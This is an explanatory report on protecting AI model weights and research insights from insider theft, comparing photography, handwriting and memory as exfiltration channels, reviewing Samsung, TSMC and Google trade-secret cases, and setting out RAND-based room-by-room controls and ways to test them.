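Modules fail, so the site needs a backup of the master key. A complete copy in a safe would bring back the slip-of-paper problem, but the site can split the backup into shares and store them in different places. If the data keys also stay out of reach, one dishonest employee can no longer open a stolen drive with something small enough to memorize. The employee would have to copy the decrypted weights, and the limits on ports, copying time and outgoing data would apply again.

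## How small secrets leave: photographs, notes and memory

A hardware module can store a master key without ever displaying it, but a company can't hide its configurations, code and research ideas from the people who work with them. Anyone who can read something can also photograph it, copy it out by hand or remember part of it.

### What each channel can carry

A screen with 60 lines of 80 characters holds 4,800 characters, or about 5 kB, so one or two photographs can record a whole training configuration. A 30,000-line codebase fills 500 such screens. Someone who scrolled through it and took a photograph every 10 seconds could record it all in about 83 minutes. A 4K monitor with small type, at 8 by 16 pixels per character, fits about 65,000 characters, which one sharp photograph could still capture.

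Model weights are still too large to steal in these ways, because one terabyte would take about 15 million photographs, even of the densest screen. Software that automatically displayed data for a camera could speed this up, so a site also has to control which programs can run on its machines.

Adults copy text by hand at roughly 20 words a minute, or about 2 characters a second. The table compares handwriting with photography and memory. The memory figures use Thomas Landauer's estimate of 2 bits a second, explained below, and count each character of the configuration and code as 8 bits. All times assume no breaks.

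| Channel | Assumed rate | 256-bit key | 2 KB configuration | 1.2 MB codebase (30,000 lines) | 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | One screen of up to 60 lines and 5 kB every 10 seconds | 1 photograph | 1 or 2 photographs | 83 minutes | 63 years |
| Handwriting | 2 characters a second | 32 seconds | 17 minutes | 167 hours | 16,000 years |
| Memory | 2 bits a second | 2 minutes | 2.2 hours | 1,300 hours | 127,000 years |

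Accuracy can matter as much as speed when copying a secret. One wrong character makes a key useless, and a misplaced decimal point in a learning rate can ruin a training run, but an idea is still useful when paraphrased. A phone photograph preserves every character, and the phone can send it out of the building over its mobile connection within seconds. The site's egress limit doesn't apply to that connection, and a guard at the exit may find nothing.

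Speech also conveys information quickly. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) measured 17 languages and found that speakers convey about 39 bits a second in all of them. By Landauer's estimate, a listener would remember only about a twentieth of that, but a phone left recording would capture all of it. An hour of talk is roughly 9,000 words, or 50 kB of text.

### How much a person can memorize

Older estimates of human memory were based on the number of synapses, the connections between brain cells, which researchers put at 10¹³ to 10¹⁵. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, an essay on the computer scientist Ralph Merkle's website, argues that the brain is highly redundant, so many synapses may add nothing to its capacity. Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, instead measured how much people remembered.

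In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), Landauer drew on experiments in which people had studied material such as text or pictures and taken a test later. The calculation went roughly as follows:

1. Find how often people who studied the material answer correctly, and how often people would do so by guessing.
2. Convert the improvement into bits. If studying raises the chance of picking the right word from 1 in 8 to 1 in 4, for example, it has supplied one bit.
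3. Divide by the time spent studying.

The answers came out near 2 bits a second for quite different kinds of material. Over an eight-hour working day, that gives:

2 bits × 28,800 seconds = 57,600 bits ≈ 7 kB

Landauer also allowed for forgetting, and estimated that an adult's memory holds about a billion bits, or 125 MB. A terabyte is 8,000 times larger.

Later experiments suggest that people can memorize more than 2 bits a second. Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008) showed people 2,500 pictures of objects for three seconds each. The subjects could later usually tell a picture they had seen from one of the same object in a different state. The researchers calculated that this requires remembering at least 17.8 bits per picture, or about 6 bits per second of viewing. Memory athletes are faster. The order of a shuffled deck of cards contains 226 bits, and the best competitors memorize it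 in under 13 seconds, though they only have to retain it briefly.

A thief faces a harder task than most of these subjects did, because recognizing something is easier than writing it down exactly. Bonneau and Schechter (2014) tested exact recall by teaching people random 56-bit codes through repeated logins to a website. Eventually, 94 percent of participants typed the whole code from memory, and 88 percent could still recall it at least three days later. Learning the code took a little under 12 minutes, spread over about ten days, or 0.08 bits a second. At that rate, a 256-bit key would take nearly an hour of practice. So an ordinary employee could memorize a key, but probably not from one glance at a screen, and 7 kB a day looks far too high for exact text.

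The estimate may be less excessive when someone needs to remember only the meaning of a text. Ordinary English contains only about one bit of new information per character for a fluent reader, because the reader can predict much of what comes next. Someone who wants the substance of a design document therefore has much less to remember than its file size suggests.

### Why experts remember more

Chase and Simon (1973) showed chess positions to a master, a good amateur and a beginner for five seconds each. When the position came from the middle of a real game, the master put about 16 pieces back correctly from memory, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the researchers arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared. The usual explanation is that a master sees familiar groups of pieces and remembers each group as one item.

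McKeithen, Reitman and colleagues (1981) found the same pattern with computer programs. Expert programmers recalled more of a working program than novices did, but they had no advantage when the researchers scrambled its lines.

An AI researcher reading a configuration has the same advantage as the master. If 90 of its 100 settings are standard, the researcher only has to remember the ten unusual ones, perhaps 200 bytes instead of 2 KB, while a cleaner would have to remember all 100. The researcher has no such advantage with a random key, because it has no familiar structure.

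Expertise also affects what people retain after they leave. Former psychology students, tested up to 12 years after a course, forgot names faster than concepts, and their knowledge of research methods hadn't measurably declined. A departing researcher will probably forget the exact learning rate long before the reason for choosing it.

### Twelve notebook pages from Samsung

South Korean prosecutors say that a Samsung researcher took handwritten notes of a chip recipe out of the company. The recipe covers more than 600 steps for making 18-nanometer DRAM, a memory chip that cost Samsung 1.6 trillion won to develop. Prosecutors allege that the researcher copied out hundreds of the steps before joining the Chinese chipmaker CXMT, according to a Reuters report carried by 96.3 Jack FM. *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026), citing the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo, reports that the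 notes filled 12 notebook pages. At perhaps 40 characters a step, the full recipe would be about 25 kB and take three to four hours to write out.

The suspect chose handwriting because copying or photographing files seemed too easy to detect, according to VnExpress' *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*. Photographs did advance the case in 2022, after investigators searching a server found pictures of the recipe in a presentation file. 채 reports that the researcher later complained that a colleague had taken pictures despite instructions not to.

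The case also offers some evidence about how far memory can replace notes. CXMT first tried to make the chips from its engineers' collective memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*. One former Samsung employee, surnamed Jeon, told the trial court that engineers could reconstruct the recipe from memory, then told the appeal court that this was impossible. The reversal is weak evidence because Jeon was by then admitting guilt and seeking a shorter sentence. Most of the other defendants maintain that CXMT's engineers developed the process by pooling their experience and memories.

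The case is still in court. The alleged copyist is a fugitive in China under an Interpol notice. In October 2026 the Seoul High Court cut Jeon's sentence from seven years to five, partly for testifying in related trials (이, 2026, *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*). Prosecutors have indicted ten people and are seeking sentences of 3 to 15 years for six of them, who are being tried together. Their verdict is scheduled for February 17, 2027 (진, 2026, *'삼성 D램 기술 CXMT 유출 혐의' 2명, 징역 10년·7년 구형*).

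### Screens photographed away from TSMC

Chen Li-ming left the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, then joined the Taiwan arm of Tokyo Electron, a TSMC equipment supplier. From August 2023, Chen repeatedly asked former colleagues to open internal documents on their company laptops, then photographed the screens with a phone. 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026) reports that the documents included secrets of TSMC's 2-nanometer process. A second engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, got into TSMC's systems with an unwitting colleague's password and sent photographs to Chen Li-ming.

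Some of the photography took place in restaurants and private homes, where the colleagues logged in remotely, according to 凤凰网's *台积电泄密案新进展* (2026), a reposted news item that puts the total at more than ten documents. Even a perfectly enforced phone ban inside TSMC's buildings couldn't have prevented the off-site photography, because a camera ban protects a document only if people can't open it anywhere else.

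Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected both Chens' appeals on July 30, 2026, which made their sentences final (Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026)). Chen Li-ming received ten years and Chen Wei-chieh six. Two engineers who had opened documents received sentences of three years and two years, and didn't appeal.

### Files uploaded from Google's network

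According to the US Justice Department's indictment, Google software engineer Linwei Ding used a company laptop, rather than a camera or notebook, to copy confidential material into new documents, then uploaded them over Google's own network to a personal cloud account. Ding uploaded more than 1,000 files over about a year, starting in May 2022. They described the chips and software of Google's AI data centers. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

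A search at the door would have found nothing, and an egress limit designed for model weights would hardly have helped. Stopping this kind of theft depends on noticing which documents leave and where they go. If a site bans phones from its offices but lets laptops upload to personal accounts, staff can still take documents by the easier method.

### Field trials of visual hacking

Visual hacking means reading or photographing sensitive information that people have left in view. RAND cites 157 trials from 2016 that the Ponemon Institute, a US research company, ran in the offices of 46 companies in eight countries. In each trial, an investigator posing as a temporary worker walked around looking at desks and screens, took papers marked confidential and photographed a screen with a phone, all in view of the staff.

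The investigator obtained sensitive information in 91 percent of the trials, about half of it from computer screens. Staff failed to challenge the investigator in roughly two-thirds of them, so it seems unwise to rely on colleagues to notice a raised phone.

The 91 percent figure needs some discounting. 3M, which sells privacy filters for screens, sponsored the work. The companies had agreed to take part and let the investigator in, so the trials didn't test their entrances. A trial also counted as a success if the investigator obtained a single sensitive item, even one as minor as a staff directory. The trials took place in ordinary offices, and a room that bans phones would probably do better, if only because staff would know that any visible phone was a violation.

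### What a camera ban stops and what it only slows

A camera ban stops people from making fast, exact copies that are easy to deny. Photographing a screen takes about a second, and the person holding the phone can claim they were reading a message. Where phones are banned, that excuse doesn't work, and a guard doesn't have to prove that anyone took a picture.

How much the ban helps depends on the size of the secret. Copying the 1.2 MB codebase takes 83 minutes with a camera and 167 hours by hand, so for most purposes the ban prevents it. Copying a configuration takes a few seconds with a camera and 17 minutes by hand. Colleagues might notice, but plenty of people have a reason to write at their desks for that long. A key takes about half a minute to write down, or perhaps a minute or two with checking, so the ban adds little protection, and keeping the key off the screen works much better.

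The Samsung allegations suggest that copying by hand can be fast enough to steal a valuable industrial process. A site that bans cameras but lets people take notebooks home only slows the theft of anything shorter than a few dozen pages. Controlling paper solves part of this problem, but a person can still memorize a few settings each day and write them down at home.

Device rules can't stop people from remembering an idea or talking about it. The Chinchilla rule takes a few seconds to say, and an engineer who understands it doesn't need notes. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human intelligence threats, such as drawing secrets out of people in conversation, as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states.

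### Need-to-know limits, departures and the law

The main way to keep people from carrying secrets out in memory is to limit what each person learns. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalization the central principle of insight security. They tighten it at each level from ISL2 to ISL5, to reduce both the number of places where an insight exists and the number of people who know all of it. If four teams each know a quarter of a training recipe, one departing employee can't take the whole recipe. This works best for secrets with many parts. A company can't usefully divide a one-sentence idea, so it can only limit how many people hear it, which slows research if many people need it. At the highest levels, the RAND team expects restrictions to extend to researchers' travel and communications.

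Companies should take particular care when employees leave, since the alleged Samsung copyist was about to join a competitor. A company can end a departing employee's access to sensitive projects as soon as it learns of the move, collect notebooks and devices, and list in writing what remains confidential. It should also check what the person has opened and sent. Ding's uploads lasted about a year and ended months before Ding resigned, so a review of only the final few weeks would have missed them.

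Trade-secret law generally covers memorized information too. In 2008 the Ohio Supreme Court ruled in *Al Minor & Associates v. Martin* that a client list remained a trade secret even though a former employee had reconstructed it from memory. An employee may still use general skills and experience in a new job, and these can be hard to separate from a secret training method. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a court needs evidence of threatened misuse to restrict someone's new employment and can't do so merely because of what that person knows. California, where several leading AI companies are based, also refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor.

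South Korea's Supreme Court strengthened the law against passing on secrets in early 2026, when it ruled that obtaining a trade secret, disclosing it to a colleague and using it are separate crimes (Moon, 2026, *Supreme Court raises criminal stakes in Samsung chip tech leak*). The court sent back the case of a former Samsung manager whom an appeal court had sentenced to six years.

Prosecutors still have to prove that the information passed from one person to another, which is difficult when the transfer leaves no digital trace. In the current Samsung trial, one engineer's lawyer argues that no email, chat message, USB record or document property connects the engineer to the disputed files. Prosecutors have answered partly with testimony from Jeon, who worked at CXMT at the time.

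## Choosing controls for each room and target

A rule that protects a compute hall can be pointless in an office, so a planner has to work through a site one room at a time. The procedure has five steps:

1. List what people can read or pick up in the room, and in what form: files, drives, screens, paper, whiteboards or conversation.
2. For each item, find the smallest object or recording that could carry it. For a 4-bit copy of a large model this is a memory card, and for a key it is a slip of paper.
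3. Check who has access to the item and how long they could work on it unnoticed.
4. Choose the cheapest control that removes something the theft needs, such as a readable copy, a working port or a way out.
5. Decide how to test the control.

At the operations desk, one photograph of a screen could capture a configuration or a password. Operators sit there for whole shifts, so the site can't protect these secrets by keeping visits short. Phone lockers outside the door would prevent photographs. But a password can be copied by hand in seconds, so it is better to change the software to never display one. Someone can test this by opening every screen available to an operator and looking for passwords.

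The list in step 1 should come from a search of the room, because site plans leave out forgotten copies. RAND warns that even if a system is otherwise well protected, a thief can steal the weights from a less secure copy. The search might find an old test server in a cupboard or a printed recovery key in a drawer.

The cost in step 4 includes staff time, because a technician disables a port once, whereas guards have to search people every day. Most rooms have several routes to theft, and spending more to block one doesn't make up for leaving another open. The planner should therefore repeat the step until every route lacks at least one necessary condition, then add independent layers if the site expects stronger attackers.

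### How each control affects each target

In the table below, a control stops a theft if it removes something the theft needs. It slows a theft if it forces the thief to take more time, find an accomplice, use another route or run a higher risk of getting caught. The marks are rough judgments based on the assumptions that each control works as intended, that the site has no other controls (except in the row that combines two bans), and that exit screening finds drives reliably but often misses memory cards.

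| Control | Weights copied to a device | Installed drive carried out | Code | Key on a screen or paper | Insight that staff know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone and camera ban | Slows | No effect | Slows | Slows | No effect |
| Storage-media ban | Slows | No effect | Slows | No effect | No effect |
| Both bans together | Stops | No effect | Slows | Slows | No effect |
| Disabled ports | Stops | No effect | Slows | No effect | No effect |
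| Encryption at rest | No effect | Stops | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Drive inventory | No effect | Slows | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Exit screening | Slows | Stops | Slows | No effect | No effect |
| Two-person rule | Slows | Slows | Slows | Slows | No effect |
| Clean desks | No effect | No effect | Slows | Slows | Slows |
| Compartmentalization | Slows | No effect | Slows | Slows | Slows |

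Banning both phones and storage devices stops someone from copying the weights, as long as work laptops stay in the room. Both bans are needed because a phone can serve as a disk and a memory card works without a phone.

A compute hall needs both disabled ports and encryption at rest, because someone could get around disabled ports by pulling out a drive, and around encryption by copying files that a running machine decrypts for them.

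A two-person rule slows a theft rather than preventing it, because the two people may be working together or one may not be paying attention. In its general catalog of security controls, which Thiergart and colleagues use as the basis for their draft, the US standards agency NIST suggests rotating these duties to make collusion harder.

Clean-desk rules protect passwords as well as documents. The version from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues requires staff to lock up printouts, notebooks, whiteboard photos and removable media when not in use. The group also repeats a figure from RAND's earlier report that 57 percent of employees write passwords on sticky notes. A passerby can find such things quickly. In the 2016 visual-hacking trials, the investigators finished in under 15 minutes in 49 percent of attempts.

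None of the controls in the table stops someone who knows an insight from leaving with it. Clean desks and compartmentalization only reduce the number of people who learn it.

### Device and search rules in published frameworks

The levels for insights and the SL5 draft contain the most detailed public rules on devices, searches and working in pairs.

| Framework | Devices and media | Searches and inspections | People |
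|---|---|---|---|
| ISL3 | No removable media, apart from tightly controlled exceptions; no personal devices on research networks; unneeded ports disabled | Random spot checks of workspaces; some computers taken apart to look for hidden hardware | Clean desks; formal compartments |
| ISL4 | No phones, wearables, USB drives or other outside devices in secure research areas | Physical screening for devices; screening of everyone who leaves a secure workspace | At least two people for any access to the most sensitive insights |
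| ISL5 | Data moves between separate compartments only on approved physical media | Checks of the media and contents before and after each transfer | No remote work on insights; nobody works in two of the top compartments |
| SL5 draft | No wireless devices, cameras or microphones in protected areas | Interlocking doors at every entrance and exit | Two authorized people present at all times; continuous escorts for others |

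Brass-Gershovich and colleagues bar removable media from the room at ISL3 but phones only at ISL4. This order is odd for insights, since a camera is the more obvious threat to them. ISL3 is meant to protect against disgruntled employees, but it lets a researcher keep a phone beside the screen. Its screen-capture controls block software screenshots but not a camera. A company at ISL3 that worries about photographs should adopt the ISL4 phone rule early, at least in its most sensitive rooms.

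At ISL4, guards look for hardware, drives, printouts and photographs. They may inspect bags and clothing or use walk-through detectors. The RAND team would make searches more thorough for more sensitive areas.

Thiergart and colleagues divide a site into Red Zones, where people or machines can reach the protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it. The bans on wireless devices and cameras apply in every Red Zone, and technicians must remove or disable the wireless hardware in the site's own equipment. Only people with the highest of five clearance levels may enter a Red Zone without an escort, so vendors and even staff one level down need one.

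These rules depend on where the protected network extends, not only on where the weights are. A remote research office on that network is a Red Zone, so its researchers couldn't keep phones at their desks even though the weights are in another building. Read literally, the escort rule also requires every researcher there to have the clearance meant for custodians of the weights or be escorted by a custodian. That would be very expensive in a large office, and a lighter rule seems reasonable where nobody can reach the weights.

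The draft does distinguish between targets in its construction requirements. Red Zones follow a subset of the US government's rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence, chosen according to the threats the operator fears. Soundproofing, for example, can keep someone outside from overhearing a training method, but it doesn't stop a person from carrying out a drive.

Commercial data centers already use some of these controls. In its public description of Azure's physical security, Microsoft says that only approved devices are allowed on the data center floor, that people go through full-body metal detection when they enter and leave, and that cameras cover the front and back of every server rack. Google has said that it tracks its equipment by barcode and asset tag from purchase to destruction, and uses metal detectors and video surveillance to keep hardware from leaving without permission.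 Neither description gives the size of the smallest object the screening can detect, so an outsider can't tell how well it would detect memory cards.

### RAND's objection to matching controls to insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND define a full set of measures for each class of attacker. They deliberately avoid matching individual controls to types of insight, because one insight often exists in several forms at once and they think such a list would be incomplete and could mislead people. A thief could get a training recipe, for instance, by copying the code, taking the internal document or drawing the recipe out of a developer in conversation. If the company files the recipe under "code" and locks down its code repository, the other two routes stay open.

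A site could instead match controls to the medium in each room, without sorting the insights into types. A recipe on a whiteboard requires a camera ban and someone to wipe the board, while one in a code repository requires file permissions, port controls and logs. The RAND team's own appendix gives this approach some support, since it suggests drawing the boundaries between compartments partly by medium, such as code, documents or unwritten knowledge.

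Matching by medium does show which controls are useless in a room. But it doesn't show whether the insight is safe, because a thief needs only one copy. Suppose a recipe exists in five places, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of leaking in a year. The chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent

Modest protection everywhere can be better than excellent protection in one room. Cutting the risk in one place to 1 percent lowers the total risk only to 35 percent, while cutting it to 5 percent in each of the five places lowers the total to 23 percent.

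The objection is right about insights, so the planner needs a second list. The first list shows what each room contains. The second shows everywhere that each of the company's most valuable insights is held, including on laptops at home and in people's memories. Any entry on the second list without a control is a gap that the room-by-room list may have missed. People carry what they know from room to room, so the site also has to limit who learns each insight.

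### Compartmentalization, level by level

The RAND team explains compartmentalization with a fictional company that has developed a recipe for training models with much less compute than its competitors need. Dr. Chen, a researcher on the team that selects training data, wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

| Level | How Chen gets an answer | What a thief who takes over Chen's account can reach |
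|---|---|---|
| No protection | A colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read | The full recipe |
| ISL1 | Chen reads the full recipe in a repository open to every employee | The full recipe and other teams' insights |
| ISL2 | Chen's manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary | The data team's material and the summary |
| ISL3 | A researcher prepares a summary without the techniques, and the system logs the transfer and raises an alert | The same, but requests to many teams would attract attention |
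| ISL4 | Two people approve the summary, which carries a mark unique to its recipient | The same, and the other team's files use separate encryption keys |
| ISL5 | An administrator passes on the request, and two people hand over the summary on removable media | The same, with no network connection to the other team |

The step from ISL1 to ISL2 costs very little and greatly reduces what a phone could photograph. At ISL1, the recipe can appear on any employee's screen, so a camera ban would have to cover the whole company. At ISL2, it should appear only where the training team works, so a ban in that area would address most of the camera risk. A site should therefore limit access to an insight before deciding which rooms need phone lockers.

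The later steps interfere more with research. At ISL5, Chen doesn't even know who works on the recipe. The RAND team acknowledges that keeping people in a single compartment is especially hard in AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

The summary also needs protection, because a competitor might pay well to know which kinds of data make training more efficient, even without the recipe. Whoever prepares the summary has to judge what a knowledgeable reader could infer from it. At ISL5, the summary travels on removable media, so the site needs an exception to its media ban, with a record of each item and two people to carry out the transfer.

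### The dispute over expensive physical measures

Some of the cybersecurity experts in the insights study doubted the value of advanced physical measures that most of the intelligence experts considered essential. These measures included soundproofing, defenses against stray electronic signals and specially shielded facilities.

The group that wanted strong security and the group that stressed its expense disagreed less than this suggests. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, both generally accepted that security was needed and that strong security would be expensive. They disagreed mainly about whether the benefits justified the cost for a particular organization. The study was also small. Its 20 participants included four experts in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in attacks that use human intelligence.

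The experts RAND interviewed for its earlier weights report disagreed even more widely. Some thought the level 3 measures were enough against every class of attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They agreed more about which measures belonged at each level than about which ones contributed most to security.

The intelligence experts probably know more about how states collect secrets, so a company that expects a state to target it should give their view more weight. Even such a company may not need to shield every room. The disputed examples are mostly costly construction, so a company can start with phone lockers or a drive inventory, which don't depend on how the dispute is resolved.

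Deciding when to start building is harder. The RAND team warns that shielding, changes to buildings and exit-screening procedures take a long time to put in place. A company that waits for clear evidence of a state attack may act too late, so it makes sense to leave space for these measures in a new building even if nobody has decided to pay for them.

### A worked site with three rooms

Consider a hypothetical company with a three-trillion-parameter model. The 4-bit file takes up about 1.8 TB, because scaling factors and higher-precision parts raise the average to about 0.6 bytes per parameter. The company mainly worries about a dishonest employee or contractor. It encrypts all its drives and keeps the master key in a hardware module. Its site has these three rooms:

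| | Compute hall | Spares room | Research office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | 500 servers with eight drives each | 200 blank drives, plus failed drives awaiting destruction | Code, documents and whiteboards, but no weights |
| People | 20 technician visits a day | Five visits a day | 150 researchers |
| Smallest useful thing to carry | A memory card if a port works, otherwise a drive | A failed drive | A photograph, a page of notes or nothing |
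| Devices | No phones, cameras or storage media; ports disabled | No powered computers | No removable media; phones banned in one project room |
| People working alone | Never | Not while the cabinet of failed drives is open | Yes |
| Search on leaving | Everyone | Everyone | Nobody |

**Compute hall.** Each server keeps a complete 4-bit copy of the model on one of its eight drives, so the hall contains 500 full copies. The disabled ports stop a technician from copying the model to a memory card, and encryption protects the drives. Technicians work in pairs. If each of the 20 daily visits lasts 45 minutes, the second person adds 15 hours of work a day, or about two full-time jobs. Guards spend two hours a day searching 40 people, at three minutes each.

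The company also wants to know quickly if a drive goes missing. Counting 4,000 drives by hand every day would be tedious, and the monitoring software can't distinguish a stolen drive from a failed one. But if 1 percent of drives fail each year, the software will report only 40 failures a year. Sending someone to check the slot each time, at 15 minutes a visit, takes 10 hours a year. These checks take far less staff time than the two-person rule and should come first.

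Some repairs require a USB device. The company can keep a few approved ones in the hall, record each use and never let anyone take them out. RAND is stricter at WSL5, where staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault.

**Spares room.** The 40 drives that fail each year end up here. One in eight contains the full model, so about five complete copies pass through the room each year. If the company destroys failed drives once a quarter, each waits about 45 days on average, and the room holds an average of about five failed drives. Weekly destruction reduces that to 0.4 drives and requires no new equipment if the company already owns a shredder.

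Until then, the failed drives stay in a locked cabinet that takes two people to open, and someone checks their serial numbers every day. The blank drives are worth stealing only for their resale value, so a weekly count is enough, which takes 33 minutes at 10 seconds a drive. Ordinary theft can still expose data if thieves don't care what a drive contains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a US Navy shipyard contractor who went to prison for stealing almost $600,000 worth of computer equipment, including hard drives and computers associated with sensitive systems.

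**Research office.** If each of the 150 researchers leaves the office three times a day, searching them all takes 22.5 hours of guard time, or about three full-time guards. The guards might find a drive, but no weights are stored in the office, and a researcher can leave with an insight without carrying anything.

The company focuses instead on one project room, where 12 researchers work on an unreleased training recipe. They leave phones and smartwatches in lockers, keep their notebooks in the room and wipe the whiteboards at the end of the day. They can open the recipe only on the computers in the room, because a camera ban wouldn't help if they could also open it at home. The main drawback is that they can't work on the recipe remotely. The other 138 researchers keep their phones but can't see the recipe.

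If the company expected a state to target its insights, it would instead move toward ISL4 and screen everyone leaving any secure workspace, including the project room. It would also need to worry about people outside overhearing conversations.

### A search that finds drives but misses cards

Suppose the guards find 95 percent of drives but only 10 percent of memory cards. The figures are invented, but a search will generally find large objects more easily than small ones. The value of such a search depends on what the thief has to carry:

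| Room | What the thief has to carry | Chance that the search finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Spares room | A drive | 95 percent |
| Compute hall with disabled ports | A drive | 95 percent |
| Compute hall with working ports | A memory card | 10 percent |
| Research office | Notes, or nothing | Close to zero |

Exit searches work well in the spares room because the data is on drives and the room has no computer to copy it onto anything smaller. But if technicians set up a bench there to test used drives, someone with access to the decryption keys could copy a drive's contents to a memory card. The company should keep such a bench elsewhere or apply the compute hall's rules to the spares room.

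In the compute hall, the effectiveness of the exit search depends on the port controls. One working port lets a thief carry out a memory card instead of a drive, which cuts the chance of getting caught from 95 percent to 10 percent. A company considering a better scanner should first check that every port is disabled, because disabling any that still work may improve the search more and cost less.

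A weak search is more useful if the thief has to make many trips. Suppose the company had left its drives unencrypted but spread each copy of the model over 24 of them. Someone carrying out one drive at a time would need 24 trips. Even if each search had only a 10 percent chance of finding the drive, the chance of passing all of them would be:

0.9²⁴ ≈ 8 percent

This assumes the searches are independent. If the guards always miss the same thing, the thief can get past them every time, so guards and search methods should vary.

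### Testing the rules

A written ban doesn't show that anyone follows it. The site can test most of its controls with harmless objects and files:

| Control | Test | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exit search | Authorized testers carry out marked blank drives and cards | The share found is low or varies widely between guards |
| Phone ban | Staff sweep the room at random times | The same room keeps producing phones |
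| Disabled ports | A tester plugs a harmless device into randomly chosen computers | A computer accepts it, or nobody receives an alert |
| Encryption | A tester tries to read a randomly chosen failed drive without its key | Any file is readable |
| Drive inventory | A manager secretly removes a drive and records how long it takes someone to notice | A thief could have left the site by then |
| Clean desks | Someone walks through the office in the evening | Passwords, notebooks or training details are in view |
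| Compartmentalization | An employee asks for material outside their role | A colleague sends it |

A few successful tests don't show that a search is reliable. If guards find all of 20 test drives, the site can be 95 percent confident only that they find at least 86 percent of drives. To show with the same confidence that they find at least 95 percent, they would need to find 59 in a row. The site should record results for drives and cards separately, because a high combined rate could hide the fact that guards rarely find cards.

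Testing each control separately can also miss a route between them, so testers should try the whole theft, from finding a readable copy of the weights to leaving the building with it. At WSL4, RAND calls for both automated and manual attempts to steal the weights, and for a team of testers to challenge the physical security. NIST's catalog includes regular tests of whether data can leave. A site can test with a file of random numbers as large as the model, so that a successful theft doesn't expose the real weights.

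Insights are harder to test because nobody can check what a person remembers. For ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest giving people slightly different versions of a sensitive document, such as a training recipe with one altered setting. If a version appears outside the company, the alteration shows which person or group it came from. This works only if the leaked material includes the altered detail, which someone who passes on just the general idea may leave out. The company also has to keep the altered settings from ruining a real training run.

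RAND's measures for WSL4 include occasional tests of employees' integrity. These may catch someone willing to break the rules, but they can also damage trust, so a site should test its equipment and procedures first. For ISL4, the insights study suggests mandatory vacations and job rotation for people with special privileges. A replacement may notice an unexplained account or a missing drive that the usual employee has been covering up.

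Sites should also track how often they grant exceptions. If a site approves 30 outside USB devices a month for its compute hall, the media ban there mostly adds paperwork. The manager should find out why people need the devices and provide a safer way to do the work, such as a site-owned tool that stays in the hall.
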